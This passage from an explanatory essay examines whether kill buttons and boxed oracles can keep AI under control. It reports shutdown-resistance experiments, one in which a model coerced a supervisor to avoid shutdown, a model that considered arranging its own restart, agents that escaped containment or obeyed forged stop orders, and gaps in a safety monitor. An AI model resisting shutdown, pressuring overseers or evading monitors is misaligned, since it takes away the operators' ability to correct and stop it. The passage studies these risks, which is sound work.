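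Whether such a check exists depends on the question. For example, a city might have 1,024 water pipes, one of which is leaking. If the pipes lie in 32 districts of 32 pipes each, the first oracle can identify the district, and a meter there can confirm the leak before the second oracle identifies the pipe. If engineers had numbered the pipes at random, the first five bits of the leaking pipe's number would only narrow the search to 32 pipes scattered across the city. The engineers might have to dig up all 32 to check those bits, which is the work they wanted the oracle to spare them.

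The same problem limits how often operators can use a short-answer oracle, since a thousand yes-or-no answers can encode about 125 ordinary characters of text.

### Good advice that anyone can use

Even a true answer with no hidden flaw may help the wrong person. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, from October 2026, opens with an example in which the chatbot Claude Opus 5.5 refused to suggest ways of making a coworker unhappy. When the user instead claimed to fear such treatment from a coworker and asked what to expect, it gave examples. A bully could get the same examples by pretending to be a worried coworker.

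The paper examines whether an AI could find advice that helps only the person with good intentions. It models a defender and an attacker with directly opposed interests. The AI can work out the best strategy, but it can't tell which of them is asking, so both receive the same advice.

Suppose a guard can protect one of two warehouses each night, and a thief attacks one. The first holds goods worth 1, and the second holds goods worth 3. The guard does best by protecting the second on three nights out of four, chosen at random. The expected loss is then 0.75 whichever warehouse the thief attacks.

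If the AI publishes this strategy, the thief can use it to find his own. He sees that the guard sometimes protects each warehouse, so his best plan must make the guard's expected loss the same for both choices. If he attacks the first warehouse with probability *q*, the guard's expected loss is *q* when protecting the second and 3 × (1 − *q*) when protecting the first. These are equal when *q* is three quarters.

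The thief could have worked this out without help, because there are only two warehouses. With thousands of options, it is hard to find which ones belong in the mixture, but the defender's strategy reveals them. The attacker then only has to solve a set of linear equations, which is much easier for a computer to split into parts and solve quickly.

From this, the paper proves that an AI can't do all three of the following in almost any large class of such games:

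- It gives the defender enough information to find her best strategy in every game.
- In at least one game, it leaves the attacker without enough information to find his.
- It gives both of them the same advice and everything they need to interpret it.

The proof assumes that the attacker can solve the linear equations and every problem the defender can solve. The result matters only if finding the best strategy from scratch is harder than solving such equations, which computer scientists believe but haven't proved. It also covers only perfect help in every game, so it doesn't rule out advice that helps the defender somewhat.

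Such advice sometimes exists in a second model in the paper, where the AI knows a fact that the players don't. If a treasure is in one of two places and each player searches one, each can expect half the treasure without advice. Telling only the defender where it is raises her expected share to three quarters, while telling both players brings it back to half. But in another game with four possible situations, the AI can raise the defender's expected payoff from ½ to ¾ by announcing the truth in the two situations where it helps her and concealing which of the other two has occurred. Announcing the truth in all four leaves her expected payoff at ½.

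An AI whose only goal is to help the defender can also leave her worse off. In one of the paper's examples, she is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker doesn't know which. Without an AI, he makes a minor attack and her payoff is 2. Suppose she has an AI that can publicly prove how strong she is. It will always do so when she is strong, because the attacker then leaves her alone and she gets 3. If the AI is silent, the attacker can therefore infer that she is weak, and he makes a major attack that gives her −10. Her average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. The AI could prevent this only by committing in advance to say nothing.

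The paper suggests screening users or having the AI ask questions that a genuine defender could answer more easily. An oracle that terminates after one answer can't ask follow-up questions, so its operators would have to do the screening themselves. Unlike the maker of a public chatbot, they can keep an answer inside the room and give it only to people they trust. The theorem doesn't apply while the answer stays secret, but it becomes relevant once they publish the answer or release a product that reveals it.

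## Would a kill button work on existing AI systems?

A kill button works only if the AI system doesn't interfere with it, it reaches every machine the system is running on, and somebody presses it in time. Researchers have mostly tested the first condition. Nearly all their experiments use agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by acting on a computer, so the results apply only partly to a question-answering AI.

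### Models that carried on after a warning

Palisade Research, an American group that studies how AI systems misbehave, ran the best-known shutdown experiments in 2025. In the version that Thorstad summarises, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems to solve one at a time. Partway through, they warned each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems.

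OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interrupted its task lowered its rate to 67%, and telling it to prioritize shutdown over everything else lowered the rate to 2%.

Thorstad doesn't find this very alarming, because the task was harmless, one study of one task can't support a broad conclusion, and most of the resistance came from a single model that already had a reputation for being risky. He suggests that most of the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. That seems too generous, since o3 and GPT-5 resisted nearly every time unless they were told not to. A kill button isn't much of a safeguard if it works only when the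 operator has mentioned it beforehand. Even a 2% failure rate is high for an emergency stop.

### Self-preservation or unclear instructions?

A model that resists shutdown while working through a list of problems may simply be trying to finish the list. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* supports this explanation. Its interpretability team, which studies how models arrive at their outputs, analysed Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in Palisade's test. They found that the model was misguidedly trying to complete what it treated as its main goal. When they stated in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. According to Thorstad, three leading models also stopped resisting when the team explained how to let the shutdown go ahead, or told them that a more capable system was about to replace them.

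The last result is hard to reconcile with a wish to survive, because news of a permanent replacement should strengthen that wish. But TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* describes updated Palisade tests in which models resisted more often when told that they would never run again. If the models were resisting only to finish their maths problems, that information should have made no difference. The two findings may still be compatible. The DeepMind team had already strengthened the instruction to comply, and a model trained on human writing could react to a sentence about never running again without working out a plan.

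Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?* reports that the psychologist Peter J. Marshall considers the remaining resistance an open question. Clarifying which instruction took priority ended it in one experiment but not in a much larger one. He also warns against inferring a survival instinct from the behaviour. A robot vacuum cleaner keeps itself running by returning to its charger, but only because it was designed to. BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, a one-week replication, also leans towards ordinary causes. It proposes checking whether resistance returns when the stakes are higher or the shutdown looks like a system fault.

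Unclear instructions seem to explain most of these results better than self-preservation does. This is only partly reassuring, because *V* in the sum *R* + (1 − *p*)*V* can be positive even if the model has no wish to survive. Here it was positive because the model had been told to solve every problem, and shutdown would have stopped it from finishing the list. The researchers could remove this reason to avoid shutdown with another instruction because it came from an instruction. Their tests don't show whether an instruction would also override a goal that a model had learned in training.

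An oracle may have the same reason to finish its answer, but it can't reach its own switch, so these rates don't apply to it. It would have to influence the operator instead. Thorstad describes an Anthropic experiment that is closer to this case. Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down, and it tried, using only text, to coerce the supervisor into cancelling the shutdown. The researchers' scenario supplied both the motive and the leverage, so the experiment is evidence that a model can do this, but it provides little evidence of how often one would.

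### Seven newer models

Biyani and colleagues tested the newer models on ordinary programming work. They cut off each recorded work session at ten different points and inserted an order to stop. The order took one of six forms, such as an emergency halt from a human overseer or a warning that the model had used 95% of its text budget. The model could ask for a signature check to confirm that the order came from a trusted operator.

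Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to stop in 0.8% of those based on a set of software bugs, 1.4% of those based on real developers' sessions and 3.6% of those based on command-line tasks. The table shows the command-line results by model and the results of two smaller experiments. In one, the models had no way to check the order. In the other, the order was forged and planted in the data they were reading.

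| Model | Ignored a genuine order it could check | Ignored a genuine order it couldn't check | Obeyed a forged order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

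Companies have good reason to train agents to distrust instructions found in files, since anyone might have put them there. This training also makes a written stop order less reliable, because an agent will ignore some real orders if they carry no signature. Training the agent to trust unsigned orders would make it obey forged ones.

In the tests based on developers' sessions, about 61% of the failures came after the model had verified the order. Some models said that the task came first or was nearly done, and Kimi K3 treated the budget warning as a reason to finish quickly. In 77% of the failures in the tests without signatures, the model kept working without refusing or asking for a delay, so an operator who watched only for refusals would have missed those failures.

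Biyani and colleagues measured what a model does once the order arrives, so a model that persuaded its operator never to give the order would score as perfectly obedient. This gap matters more for an oracle than for an agent, because an oracle's chances to interfere come almost entirely before the order is given. Biyani and colleagues also inserted the order into recordings and blocked any further work, so they never checked whether a running program actually ended.

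A kill button also differs from a written order because an operator who can cut the power to a boxed oracle doesn't need its cooperation. The 11.7% for Qwen measures how often a model declines to stop itself.

A model can also prepare for a shutdown without refusing anything. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), an internal OpenAI model working as a research assistant read in a staff chat that an update would shut down its running program. It considered arranging its own restart but dropped the idea. It then saved handover notes, warned the researchers about the interruption and asked them for a missing access key. It used the key to complete the move to the new system by itself. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said this wasn't yet misalignment, but that a model that plans for its own shutdown could make other incidents worse.

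### Training a system not to mind

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tried to train agents to be indifferent to run length, as Thornley proposes. An earlier paper, *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, had done this with very simple agents in a small grid. The newer one used neural networks and language models and tested them in situations they hadn't met in training.

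The agent plays a series of games that look identical to it, collecting coins on a grid. Each game contains a button that postpones the end, so the agent can choose between a short game and a longer one. In the *i*th game, a coin of value *c* earns a reward of

*λ*^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*,

where *a* is the number of earlier games in which the agent chose the same length, *k* is the number of lengths available, *m* is the most it could collect in a game of that length, and *λ* is a constant between 0 and 1.

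Dividing by *m* removes the advantage of a longer game. The agent gets the same reward for a coin worth 2 as for a coin worth 4 if each is the best available in the time. The other factor penalises repetition. With two lengths and *λ* at 0.9, choosing the same length again in the second game multiplies the reward by about 0.95, while switching multiplies it by about 1.05. An agent that chooses the same length ten times in a row gets 0.62 of the normal reward in the tenth game. The agent can't remember earlier games, so it can't alternate on purpose. It does best by picking a length at random and then collecting as much as it can.

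On 200 test grids, agents trained with one standard algorithm scored 0.74 for usefulness and 0.75 for neutrality, and agents trained with another scored 0.75 and 0.77. They were 11% and 18% more useful, respectively, than agents trained in the ordinary way, possibly because choosing at random kept them from memorising the training grids. A language model that answered multiple-choice questions about such games scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality.

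The forum post *Towards Shutdownable Agents* adds a harder test, in which language models could give something up to influence when shutdown happened. A perfectly neutral system would never do so. Training lowered the average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. It also cut the share of prompts where influencing shutdown was the model's most likely choice, from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to zero for Llama.

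How often a model interferes depends on how people run it. If it always takes its most likely option, it will almost never interfere. But chatbots usually pick among their options at random, in proportion to the probabilities. A model with a 30% chance of interfering at each opportunity has an 83% chance of interfering at least once in five opportunities.

It is also uncertain how far trained behaviour carries over to an unfamiliar shutdown. Thorstad discusses a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, who assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any set of rewards that fits its training. Swapping two rewards in any set that favours shutdown in a new situation gives an equally likely set that favours carrying on. With enough ways to carry on, shutdown becomes very unlikely.

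Thorstad argues that current models generalise from what they learn, much as someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes doesn't need a separate lesson about albino snakes. He seems right that they learn more than a list of cases. But Qwen ignored 0.9% of stop orders while fixing software bugs and 11.7% during command-line tasks, so good behaviour doesn't always transfer, even between two kinds of programming.

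### No single plug

Even if a model never resists, the operator has to stop it on every machine running it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that no red button exists. A company can turn off individual servers, but a powerful system runs across many machines. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) adds that these machines are in data centres around the world, with backup systems to save their work in an outage. Engineers build such services to survive the loss of some machines, so a partial shutdown may only move the work to others.

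Suppose a model runs on 200 servers, and a stop command has a 99% chance of working on each, independently of the rest. The chance that all 200 stop is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. An operator would need to confirm that each server had stopped and resend the command to any that hadn't.

Copies outside the company are harder to stop. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point said that AI now runs on phones, laptops and networks, and that people would have to find all of it before they could shut it down. Qwen's developer, for example, has published the model's weights and can't switch off other people's copies.

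Some companies therefore try to cut off what an agent needs to act. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account by blocking the agent's credentials. MuleSoft claims the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that run only with a valid licence. This would stop a copy of an AI wherever it was, if every country with advanced chips adopted the mechanism and nobody found a way around it.

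An oracle on one computer in a sealed room avoids nearly all of this. The operator can cut the power, and the oracle has no credentials to block. But the oracle in the theoretical papers is far more capable than its operators, and a system like that may need more hardware than fits in a room. Its owners may also want to let thousands of customers ask it questions. In either case, it would have the same problem as any other large model.

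In 2026, AI systems under test reached computers outside the environments meant to contain them. The theorem about BoMAI and the argument for the counterfactual oracle depend on the box holding, and neither includes an estimate of how likely that is. If harm were impossible inside an intact box but the box had a 2% chance of failing in a given year, the design could guarantee safety for that year with a probability of only 98%. The systems that got out were agents with software tools, so we can't infer from them how often the box would fail for an oracle that can only print text. But their escapes are evidence against the older view that people already know how to confine a machine and should concentrate on its motives.

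### Who notices in time?

OpenAI uses an AI monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning and alerts staff if the agent seems to be doing something dangerous. According to Axios, staff must pause the activity unless they determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a sensible default because staff can act without being certain of the danger. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before its models broke into another company's systems. It eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

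The rule helps only if the monitor raises the alarm. Anthropic tested its own monitor on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitor caught eight attacks every time, missed twenty every time, and caught the other twelve some of the time. Running it again would help only with those twelve. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

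False alarms cause a different problem. Suppose a company runs 100,000 sessions a day, one of which is dangerous, and the monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless sessions. Staff then get about 100 false alarms for each real one, and they may become careless if they have to investigate them all. If software stops every flagged session instead, about 100 customers a day lose their work needlessly.

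Whether a kill button can stop an oracle in time depends on how long the oracle runs. Operators who respond within 30 minutes can interrupt an oracle that works on a question for six hours, but not one that prints its answer in ten seconds. They can instead hold the answer until somebody has examined it, but for many questions they have no way to recognise a bad answer.

### What pressing costs

Conitzer notes that shutdown by humans depends on people correctly judging whether to turn a system off and then doing so. They may be tempted to keep it running because it is useful. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a sudden shutdown could disrupt business operations overnight. Smaller companies face more risk because they are more likely to depend on one model.

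Suppose a day's shutdown costs a model's maker £2 million, and a dangerous model left running would do £1 billion of damage, of which the maker would have to pay £50 million. Shutdown is worth the cost to society once the chance of danger exceeds 0.2%, but it is worth the cost to the maker only above 4%. If the maker's engineers put the chance at 1%, the maker has a financial reason to leave the model on, even though shutting it down would be better for society overall.

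Stopping an oracle that answers one question at a time causes much less disruption, because no payroll system or hospital stops working when the oracle shuts down. The operator loses an answer and can ask again. The theoretical papers hardly discuss this advantage of confining a system to answering questions. The advantage would shrink if companies relied on a steady supply of answers for their daily work.

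### Starting it again

Pressing the button is rarely final, because even if a system shuts itself down as intended, people may restart it in a stronger sandbox. Conitzer thinks restarting it could be reasonable if they first studied what happened and learned something that justified continuing.

Even with careful restarts, the risk adds up. Suppose each new version has a 5% chance of having a dangerous ability that nobody anticipated and that doesn't trigger the shutdown. Over ten versions, the chance that at least one has such an ability is about 40%. Conitzer points out that the same worry applies to any safety method that relies on people switching a system off when they notice something disconcerting.

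Self-destruction after each answer makes the warning from an emergency stop harder to notice. Operators who restore the same saved copy for every question restart it all day, so they can't tell from a run ending that something went wrong. They would need to treat an emergency stop differently from an ordinary one, for example by requiring someone outside the team to approve the next run.

### From answers to actions

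The operators of an oracle have one more chance to stop harm, because nothing happens until a person acts on the answer. Companies have a reason to remove this step, because it slows work down. Suppose a system can find and correct a fault in a company's software in two minutes, and an engineer needs 30 minutes to read, check and install the correction. One engineer can handle 16 faults in an eight-hour day, while an agent that installs its own corrections could handle 240. A competitor that drops the engineer's review loses the safeguard, but it will look far more productive until something goes wrong.

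A short program that passes an oracle's answers to other software turns the oracle into an agent, without the need for a new model. Congressman Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, gave the shift to agents as a reason for legislation. "We are moving from AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions," he said, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026).

### What the law requires

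Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can bring them to a safe halt with a stop button or a similar procedure. This requirement doesn't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The Act classifies systems largely by use, so an oracle that ranked job applicants would probably need a stop function, while one that answered a laboratory's chemistry questions might not.

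The United States has no equivalent federal law. Congressman Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, according to Lieu's announcement, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, and disobeying an emergency order could bring fines of up to $20 million a day. The bill had stalled by September. On 16 September, the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act.

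California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a kill-switch requirement in 2024, but on 18 September 2026 he ordered a panel of experts to study the idea. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* describes a state proposal that would first require the developer to contain a dangerous system. If the developer failed or refused, the state could order a shutdown, and the order would stand during any appeal. Independent experts would regularly test whether models could resist shutdown or copy parts of themselves to other servers. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Models already running on outside servers would be hard to disable, according to the proposal.

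Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told *Reason* that a government very probably couldn't use such a law quickly enough in a real incident. He also expected companies to meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. The first objection is weaker against a law that requires companies to build and test a switch than against one that lets the government order its use, because a company's own staff can press a working switch without waiting for an official. Frazier (2026) objects in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers still haven't made clear who would give the order, what it would shut off and when it would be justified.
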